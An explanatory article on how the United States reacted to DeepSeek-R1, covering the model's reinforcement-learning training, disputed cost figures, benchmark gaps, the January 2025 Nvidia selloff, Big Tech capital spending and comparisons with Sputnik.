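# How the United States Reacted to DeepSeek-R1, and Whether a Close Follower Makes a Leader Race

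## What did DeepSeek release, and how close was it to the American frontier?

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China, and an affiliate of a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free and that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later the shares of American chip companies fell steeply, and investors, officials and rival firms began to argue over whether the United States was losing its lead in AI and how it should respond.

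Their argument depended on an old question about competition, whether a close rival makes the leader hurry and take more risks. In AI, the leader is the country or company with the most capable systems, currently the United States and its companies. The follower, China, is behind and catching up. Analysts usually measure the gap in months. A small gap can change the leader's behaviour only if the leader can see it. A leader races when it responds to the rival by developing or releasing AI faster than it otherwise would have. It may also cut safety by testing less, weakening safeguards, disclosing less, or loosening its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and protections a dangerous capability requires.

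### V3, R1 and how DeepSeek made them

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose language model of the kind behind most chatbots, which it had released in late December 2024. To pre-train V3, DeepSeek used a program that adjusted the model's numerical parameters, or weights, until it could predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a huge body of text. That text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which greatly reduces the compute (computing power) needed to train and run it.

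R1 is a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes starting again. OpenAI introduced the first models of this type, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but did not publish how it trained them.

DeepSeek did publish its method, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, that is, by rewarding good outputs instead of supplying model answers to imitate. It gave the V3 base model questions with checkable answers and sampled 16 attempts at each. Simple rules set the reward. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one; for programming, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward went to attempts that kept the reasoning inside the marked space. The algorithm then scored every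 attempt against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the attempt's reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes outputs like the right attempts more likely and outputs like the wrong ones less likely. Because each attempt is scored relative to its group, DeepSeek did not need the second large model that the usual algorithm uses to estimate how well an attempt is going.

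R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps, and its answers grew longer. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with a few thousand readable worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to generate solutions to many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 samples on matters other than reasoning, then went back to the V3 base model and trained it on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

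R1 is an open-weight model, which means DeepSeek published its trained parameters. Under the MIT licence, others can freely run the model on their own machines and modify it. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that DeepSeek did not release the training data, so R1 is not fully open source. Users can also train smaller models on R1's outputs, which is called distillation, and DeepSeek released several such models itself. The company acknowledged in its paper that openness carries a risk, because anyone who can retrain a model can also remove its safety protections.

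### What the training figures cover

The most widely repeated number was V3's estimated training cost, $5.576 million. It comes from a table in the V3 report, which multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips, in less than two months. American companies could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, when Washington tightened its export controls, the rules that limit which advanced chips and chip-making tools may go there.

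So the figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said in the same passage that it left out earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. A smaller omission is the cost of training an early R1-series model, from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability in V3's final stage. The 5,000 chip-hours it lists for that stage are far too few to include training such a model.

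A second figure, about $294,000, came out later with the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*, which also appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 as Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). This figure covers what DeepSeek added on top of V3: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training samples and $82,000 for R1, again at $2 an hour. DeepSeek did not price its earlier experiments on a smaller model. The $294,000 also excludes the cost of V3, which R1 was built on. Together, the two figures come to about $5.9 million, which still covers only the final runs.

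Each number covers a single training run, so it is fairer to compare it with the cost of another run than with an American company's yearly spending. DeepSeek still looks cheap by that comparison. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, cites outside estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It adds that DeepSeek's claims were mostly self-reported and that later analyses raised doubts about them.

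### Close in what sense?

People who called R1 "close" to the American frontier (the most capable models at the time) could have meant that it was nearly as capable, that it cost less, that it came out soon after, or that DeepSeek had similar resources. The evidence differs for each claim.

DeepSeek's own results showed R1 performing about as well as the December 2024 version of o1. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating.

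| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics, mixed difficulty | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
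| SimpleQA | recall of obscure facts | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and o1 are level in mathematics and programming; a lead of 0.6 points on AIME is a fraction of one problem. o1 was ahead on science questions and far ahead on factual recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without long reasoning, scored 50.8 on the software test, beating both. DeepSeek measured R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. It also conceded that its filter for test questions in the training data could not catch paraphrases. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too strong, but a good mathematics score does not show that a model is useful.

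R1 stood out for its price. Companies sell access to models through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and receive answers. Taboga lists R1 at $0.55 per million tokens of input and $2.19 per million of output, about 27 times less than o1-preview at $15 and $60. The general-purpose GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10. A company may sell below cost to win customers, but R1's weights were public, so other firms could rent chips and serve it themselves. The low price therefore did not depend only on DeepSeek's willingness to offer it.

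How many months R1 lagged depends on which OpenAI release one counts from. R1 came four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the full o1. By then OpenAI had also announced o3, its next reasoning model, though the public could not use it until April. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Capabilities Index. The improved R1 of May 2025 scores 142.2, about the same as o1, which scores 142.7 and was then five months old. The January version of R1 was probably a little weaker than o1 on this broader set of tests.

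The best-known estimate of the time gap concerns V3 and comes from Dario Amodei's late January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was writing in defence of export controls. He compared V3, which DeepSeek had trained in November and December 2024, with his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been trained nine to twelve months before he wrote. He judged Sonnet still ahead on many tests. He concluded that V3 nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that DeepSeek had spent much less on training it.

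He also argued that the saving was roughly what people should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also worse than the American models of a year earlier, by a gap he put at a factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors would make an eightfold reduction in cost ordinary progress. He wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost about four to nine times less, which is consistent with his estimate.

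The weak point in Amodei's argument is that both multipliers are his guesses. In 2020, his team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which counted better algorithms but not hardware or other efficiencies. At that rate, the expected saving falls to little more than threefold, and V3 looks better than the trend. Outsiders cannot check Sonnet's cost either. Still, Amodei was more generous to DeepSeek than a rival had to be. He called V3 the real innovation and thought R1 was less interesting because it essentially repeated OpenAI's work on o1. He argued that training by reinforcement learning was so new that a small amount of spending still produced large gains, so several companies with a strong base model could catch up for a while. He expected this to end as spending rose.

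The popular story of a tiny company beating giants is least convincing on resources. Amodei repeated a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If the report is right, the cluster that trained V3 was about 4% of DeepSeek's Hopper chips.

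### The gap in 2026

The follower has stayed close since, though the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months. The conversion from points to months is shaky, because at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months to make up, not four. The scores also have wide margins of error, ranging from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and from 155 to 166 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

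The American company OpenAI has released an open-weight model, and China's Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

An average across many tests also hides differences between skills. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, reports that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and that open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The cyber figure is more relevant to anyone worried about dangerous uses.

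Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller gap, saying that the top Chinese models have almost completely caught up with the top American ones. In the underlying figures, reported by Business Today (2026), R1 briefly matched the best American system in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by 2.7%. But that lead is a difference in scores rather than time, and a few points near the top of a scale can take many months to gain. Stanford HAI also notes growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

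American officials see a wider gap. In 2026 their testing centre, CAISI, estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind, based partly on tests it does not publish. Unpublished tests are harder to train for, but a commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* found it suspicious that American models do best on tests that only the American government can run.

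The size of the gap also depends on how it is defined. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculated in June that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. Yet the best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, against GLM-5.2's 51. A follower can therefore match a recent model quickly and still trail the current best. Most of these measures also cover only models that outsiders can test, so they miss any that a company holds back.

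The difference in price has changed more. R1 was both close to the frontier and surprisingly cheap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on a widely used index when it appeared in July 2026, but it cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which Taboga calls frontier pricing.

### From V3 to 28 January 2025

Amodei thought V3 should have made people take notice in December. Few outside the industry did. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. Between the two releases and the reaction, American policy was moving on a timetable of its own:

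- **Late December 2024:** DeepSeek releases V3, with the $5.576 million figure in its report.
- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1. Donald Trump takes office the same day and revokes his predecessor Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety.
- **21 January:** Trump presents Stargate, a venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others that intends to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years.
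- **23 January:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which tells agencies to undo Biden-era AI policies that stand in the way of American dominance, and calls for an action plan within 180 days.
- **24–27 January:** Share prices react, and Nvidia loses 17%.
- **28 January:** The White House confirms that officials are looking into what DeepSeek means for national security.

Stargate and the executive order came after R1's release and before the market fell, but neither began as a response to DeepSeek. Companies need time to arrange a venture of Stargate's size, and Republicans had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. R1 may still have changed how Washington carried out these plans.

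## Why did share prices fall, and what happened to AI spending afterwards?

R1 had been available for a week before share prices fell. American markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, and AI shares rallied on 22 January on the news of Stargate, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025). Investors could already have read DeepSeek's estimate of V3's training cost.

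According to Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, American searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release and kept climbing until they peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of discussion on that social network, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. Share prices also moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, according to Taboga, after download figures and outside analyses had circulated. Some investors had probably waited for others to check DeepSeek's claims. But the cost figure was already a month old, so Monday's fall is a poor measure of how much anyone had learned about the technology over the weekend.

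### The record loss

The selling began in Asia on Monday 27 January and spread through Europe to New York, where shares in Nvidia, whose chips train and run most large AI models, fell 17%. No American company had ever lost so many dollars of market value in a day. The previous record was the $279 billion Nvidia lost in a day in September 2024. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst day since March 2020. The dollar loss was a record in large part because Nvidia had become so valuable. Its shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, and they traded at 56 times earnings.

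Carew and colleagues, writing for Reuters, put Nvidia's loss in market value at $593 billion, while The Edge Singapore gave $589 billion. The outlets seem to have used different closing prices. Reuters reported that Nvidia fell $24.20 to $118.42, but *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, from NBC DFW, gave a close of $118.58. With about 24.5 billion Nvidia shares, that 16-cent difference comes to about $3.9 billion, almost exactly the gap between the two estimates. Taboga's later figure of −17.0% fits the lower price, and therefore the larger loss.

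### Who lost money

Taboga compares closing prices on 24 and 27 January, and does the same for 15 and 17 July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The SOX is an index of chip companies. All figures are percentage changes.

| | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
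| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1 |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1 |

Companies that supply data centres with equipment and electricity had some of the steepest share price falls in January 2025. Vertiv, which builds data-centre infrastructure, fell 29.9%, and the power producer Vistra fell 28.3%. Vistra had been the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024 (McKenna, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, 2025) because investors expected AI to need far more power. Electricity companies whose shares had not risen as much on that expectation did better. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) lists Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power among those that rose.

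Vertiv and Vistra do not compete with DeepSeek, but their shareholders, like Nvidia's, were counting on AI companies to keep building. An analyst in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption* said these investments rested on the belief that more spending would lead to better models. If a company could get close to the frontier with one cheap training run, American firms might need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

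If investors had mainly feared that American companies would lose to China, shares in the companies that build AI models should have fallen most. Alphabet fell 4.2% and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, fell 2.1%, but Amazon barely moved and Meta rose. Meta built models too, but it gave them away and was one of the largest buyers of chips, so cheaper AI could cut its costs and it had no model sales to lose.

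A race should also have been good for Nvidia, because a leader that races buys chips faster and Nvidia is its main supplier. Investors who sold Nvidia because of R1 therefore expected American companies to respond to a close follower by spending less than they had planned.

The pattern of losses does not rule out a fear that China could win the AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares, and AI models were a small part of Alphabet's and Microsoft's business. SoftBank lost 8.3% and Oracle 13.8%, but both were partners in Stargate, so their losses could reflect either this fear or the fear of lower capital expenditure. AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) quotes one analyst on the outlook for capital expenditure and another on whether China could win the AI race. But fear of China winning does not easily explain why a Texan power company's shares fell ten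 times as much as Microsoft's.

### How much of the fall did R1 cause?

Other events around that weekend may also have moved share prices. On Sunday Trump threatened Colombia with a 25% tariff, after a week in which shares had risen on hopes of a milder trade policy. The American and European central banks were about to decide on interest rates, and several technology companies were about to report earnings. Taboga therefore uses his figures only to describe how prices moved and does not estimate how much of the movement R1 caused. He also warns against reading them as upper limits on the damage from R1, because good news in the same period may have hidden part of it.

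An event study estimates how a share would normally have moved, given the rest of the market, and subtracts that from its actual movement. The difference is the abnormal return. Zhao calculated it for American companies from 21 to 28 January, using a standard model that adjusts for the overall market, company size and share price relative to the company's assets. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%.

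Zhao focused more on companies that use AI. He counted how often managers had mentioned generative AI in earnings calls during 2023 and 2024, and found that companies where the subject had come up gained 1.2% relative to the rest. He valued this gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies. It was larger for companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which fits the idea that investors were attracted by a free model that companies could run on their own machines. The gain did not reverse over the following month. Zhao found no such effect when he repeated the test with mentions of tariffs instead of AI, so trade news is an unlikely explanation.

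The study is a preliminary draft, and its adjustment cannot remove the effect of other AI news. Zhao's window includes the Stargate announcement, which lifted the same suppliers that R1 later hurt, and 28 January, when chip shares recovered some of their losses. The −4.6% therefore reflects the combined effect of several events, and R1's own effect on suppliers was probably worse.

Investors do not usually treat a new AI model as bad news. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in the use of AI. Around releases by the leading AI companies, the most exposed firms beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The measure covers far more than chip makers, so this figure is not directly comparable with Nvidia's 17% fall, but it does suggest that R1 frightened investors because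 it seemed cheap.

Investors' alarm was fairly brief. In March 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, wrote in *Markets caught in cross-currents* that the AI scare and other worries had not spoiled a mostly positive mood.

### The same test in July 2026

Kimi K3 allows a rough check on this because it was also Chinese and close to the frontier, but not especially cheap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and it used about twice as many tokens as the median model on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 produced text at less than half the speed.

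The main American indices fell by almost the same amount after K3 as after R1, but Nvidia lost 4.6% instead of 17%. Alphabet and Meta, which build models, both lost more than Nvidia. Two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu, lost the most in Taboga's comparison. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had made the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open-weight models, but they have other large businesses, and their shares moved little. Taboga concludes that investors saw R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that one more company could sell a frontier model.

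Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that AI shares fell after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, as investors compared it to the "DeepSeek moment" and worried again that American companies would need fewer chips. SoftBank's shares fell about 9%. The release may not explain the whole drop, because chip shares were already falling before it, the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again, and companies were reporting earnings.

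Zhipu's two-day loss of 35.1% needs particular caution. *智谱暴跌，Kimi只是导火索* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 in the early hours of 17 July, Chinese time, and that Zhipu fell 28.5% that day. The shares must therefore have dropped about 9% on 16 July, before K3 was out. They fell another 19.6% on 20 July, after Taboga's window had closed. Zhipu had also just sold more than HK$31 billion of new shares. Only about 13.5% of its shares trade freely (Stephan, 2026, *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock*), and in June the share price had risen 33% in one day after a bank raised its price target.

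### Does cheaper AI reduce the demand for chips?

On the day share prices fell, several analysts thought investors had the economics backwards. The brokerage Cantor argued in a note quoted by NBC DFW that this kind of progress would leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same point on social media, citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power.

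Efficiency does not always have this effect. Total spending on computing is the cost of a task multiplied by the number of tasks, so it rises only if the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than the cost falls. Economists express this with the price elasticity of demand, ε:

number of tasks ∝ cost^(−ε), so total spending ∝ cost^(1−ε)

Suppose the cost of a task falls to a tenth. If ε is 1.3, people run about 20 times as many tasks and total spending doubles. If ε is 0.7, they run about five times as many and spending halves. In effect, Cantor and the sellers of Nvidia shares disagreed about whether ε for AI is above or below 1.

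More efficient training may not reduce AI spending either. Amodei argued in his January essay that companies put the savings into a better model because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them.

Usage has grown fast enough to offset the fall in the cost of each token. Taboga reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, a factor of about 109. Suppose every token on OpenRouter had become 27 times cheaper to produce, as large a drop as from o1-preview's price to R1's. That surely overstates the fall, but the computing used would still have grown fourfold. Traffic to the closed models of the four leading American laboratories grew almost 40 times over the same period, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

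Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI traffic. It attracts developers more than ordinary users, and some of its growth comes simply from more people choosing to use it.

Nvidia's revenue, a broader measure of AI spending, rose 86% from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, but the figures don't show that R1 caused the increase. Demand for AI could have grown for other reasons, and Nvidia's revenue had already risen by about 69% the year before, from $26 billion.

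What people used AI for also changed. Borri and colleagues found that agentic requests, in which a model calls on other software to carry out a task in several steps, rose from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. Lower prices made such work more affordable, but models also had to become good enough to do it, and nobody has separated the effect of lower prices from that of better models. The revenue figures refute the prediction that R1 would cause a lasting fall in demand for chips. They are consistent with an ε above 1 but don't establish it.

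The aftermath of K3 is consistent with this. Caixin's *Kimi新发模型K3暂停新用户订阅 其他大模型公司股价下挫* (2026) reports that Moonshot had to limit new subscriptions within days of the release because it was short of computing power.

### What the big buyers did

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft buy a large share of Nvidia's chips, so their capital spending is the most direct test of what investors feared. Capital spending goes to long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly data centres and the equipment inside them. The figures below are from the companies' announcements and results.

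| Company | Before 27 January 2025 | In the two weeks after | Spent in 2025 | Plan at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80bn on AI data centres in the year to June | quarterly spending to stay near $22.6bn | $118bn | no figure for the calendar year |
| Meta | $60–65bn | same range | $72bn | $115–135bn |
| Alphabet | an increase, without a figure | about $75bn | $91bn | $175–185bn |
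| Amazon | more than in 2024 | about $100bn | $131bn | about $200bn |

None of the four companies cut its spending plans. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced Meta's spending range on 24 January, four days after R1's release. On 29 January he told investors that it was too early to say what DeepSeek meant for capital spending, but that he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. A week later, Andy Jassy of Amazon made a version of the Jevons argument, saying that customers had not reduced their technology budgets when cloud computing became cheaper. Both men had shareholders to reassure, so their companies' later spending is better evidence than their statements. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more than the figures they gave in those two weeks.

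R1 does not seem to have pushed the four companies to spend more. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had already committed to large increases before the market fell, and Alphabet announced its $75 billion budget only eight days afterwards, which left very little time to revise a plan that large. Their spending also grew no faster after R1. Together they spent roughly $155 billion in 2023, $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, an increase of a little over 60% in the year before R1 and about the same in the year after it.

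R1 may still have made some executives keener to build and others more doubtful without changing what they bought that year, in which case these totals would not show the effect. Morningstar's Brian Colello, whom Hansen and Alpert quote, doubted from the start that the big buyers would pause, because they already wanted more chips than Nvidia could supply. In such a shortage, a company can become somewhat more or less eager to buy chips and still buy the same number.

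There is therefore good evidence that R1 did not reduce AI spending as investors had feared, and no measurable sign that it increased spending. American companies built much faster in 2025, when they had a close follower, but their spending had grown just as fast in 2024, before R1 existed.

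## Was it a "Sputnik moment", and did it speed up American policy?

Investors sold Nvidia because they thought American companies might need fewer chips. Most politicians in Washington concluded instead that the country had to build faster, and many of them compared DeepSeek-R1 to Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union put into orbit on 4 October 1957. Americans have since used "Sputnik moment" for an event that shocks a leading country into action by showing that a rival is more advanced than people thought.

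### Who used the phrase, and what they wanted

People had applied the phrase "Sputnik moment" to AI long before R1. The investor Kai-Fu Lee used it in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* to describe China's reaction when a Google program beat the country's best Go player. In June 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that America was lucky not to have had such a surprise from China, as Thierer (2025) recalled in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*. Later that year, an opinion writer in The Hill declared "AI's Sputnik moment" over a DeepSeek reasoning model, presumably the preview of R1 that the company put online in November.

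Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has a reputation for predicting the shock, based on an interview in Brunswick Review, *A Race for the World*. He must have given it in the week before R1's release, because he mentions a policy paper that OpenAI published on 13 January, and the magazine places the conversation before both Stargate and DeepSeek's launch. Lehane said that the United States "could be heading towards a Sputnik moment" because China was working hard on its models. The guess was sensible, but he named no company, V3 was already out, and he put the American lead at anywhere from six months to three years. He was arguing for more chips, data and energy, all of which OpenAI needed.

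After share prices fell, Lehane's *DeepSeek is the newest front in the AI competition* presented Stargate, whose main beneficiary was OpenAI, as the answer to China. It compared Stargate to the Arsenal of Democracy, the American industrial effort of the Second World War.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the phrase famous in a one-sentence post on Sunday 26 January, the day before Nvidia's record loss. Hetzner (2025) quotes the post in full in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. Andreessen asked for nothing in it, but five days later a partner at his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, called for open models and light regulation in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). Both help start-ups that build products on other companies' models, and the firm had invested in the two that Rampell gave as examples. Rampell also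 accused Biden of having tried to bar open models, but Biden's order had required developers to report very large training runs and commissioned a study of open-weight models, which advised in July 2024 against restricting them.

Donald Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" rather than a "Sputnik moment". On 27 January he said that American industries needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win" and promised to "unleash" technology companies, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*. He also said that a cheaper way of making AI was a positive development because companies would not have to spend as much. He announced no new programme. He had already repealed Biden's AI order and signed his own, and R1 gave him another argument for both. David Sacks, his AI adviser, openly used R1 this way, and Thierer quotes him as saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung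 American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, wrote that this Sputnik moment was exactly why Congress needed to invest in AI. In May 2024, he had asked for $32 billion a year.

The Diplomat points out that technology companies had a financial interest in talk of an arms race. On inauguration day, a week before the market fell, Scale AI, which had received military contracts worth nearly $250 million, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement claiming that "America Must Win the AI War". Warnings from interested parties can still be right, but Lehane, Sacks, Schumer and Thierer all used R1 to argue for things they already wanted.

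R1 changed some people's view of the gap between the United States and China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put the United States two to three years ahead. After R1, he called DeepSeek a turning point and said America had to invest more.

### What Sputnik set off

Five days after Sputnik's launch, President Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". The American satellite was a scientific project, due by the end of 1958. Its budget had grown from $22 million to $110 million, but nobody had asked for money to speed it up or thought of it as a race. Missiles were a separate programme and already had top priority. He conceded that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets, but said he knew nothing about their accuracy.

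Eisenhower had another reason for calm, which he could not give in public. His administration wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept that satellites may cross borders. Sputnik had just crossed them, and no government had protested. NASA's history of the period quotes Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, telling Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn". The same day, Eisenhower quietly asked for an army rocket that could launch a satellite.

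The public furore over Sputnik took several days to build, much as the alarm over R1 took a week. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, announced that the Soviets beyond doubt had a missile that could carry nuclear weapons across oceans. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, saw an issue that could help his party and his own career, and began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. On 3 November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board. Johnson's hearings opened three weeks later and lasted until January, with 73 expert witnesses, according to another NASA account. In NASA's judgement, Eisenhower's greatest error was failing to see what being second would mean to Americans.

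Within a year of Sputnik, the United States, the leader in that race, had reorganised its research system, although President Eisenhower had at first thought the satellite had little military importance. The army launched America's first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. Scientific American dates the creation of ARPA, a Pentagon agency for advanced research that is now called DARPA, to February. Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency in April, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September to train more scientists and engineers, and NASA opened on 1 October.

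People who invoke Sputnik seldom mention the "missile gap". In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies judged in a special estimate that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. In another estimate in August 1958, they thought the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that America was falling behind.

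The missile gap did not exist. According to the historian Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, the first successful spy satellite reduced the uncertainty in August 1960, but intelligence agencies had no definitive proof until late 1961. In September of that year, they estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The CIA (1975) later wrote that the real problem had been "an information gap of major proportions". By the time that gap closed, the United States had spent four years arguing about how to catch up with the Soviet Union, which was actually behind. Kennedy had also already sped up the production of American missiles, though he may have had other reasons to do so.

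A leader can therefore race because of a gap that exists only in its own estimates. It reacts to how close it believes the rival is, and secrecy, boasting and election campaigns can all distort that belief. In 1957 the Soviets hid their missiles, and the Democrats gained from assuming the worst. Secrecy mattered less in 2025 because anyone could download R1 and test it, so false claims about its abilities would have been exposed within days. But outsiders could not check what R1 had cost or how many chips DeepSeek owned, and the most dramatic stories about R1 relied on those figures.

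### Does the comparison fit R1?

The Soviet Union reached orbit before the United States, whereas DeepSeek reached a level that OpenAI had reached some months earlier, so Huw Roberts finds few meaningful parallels in RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*. He thinks a Sputnik moment would require China to surpass the United States, either by putting cheap AI to work across its economy sooner or by succeeding with a different approach, such as brain-inspired systems. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) opens with an old saying that America goes from zero to one and China from one to 100. R1 fits that saying fairly well, because DeepSeek made a cheap and widely available version of something an American company had invented, although it had to work out the method for itself.

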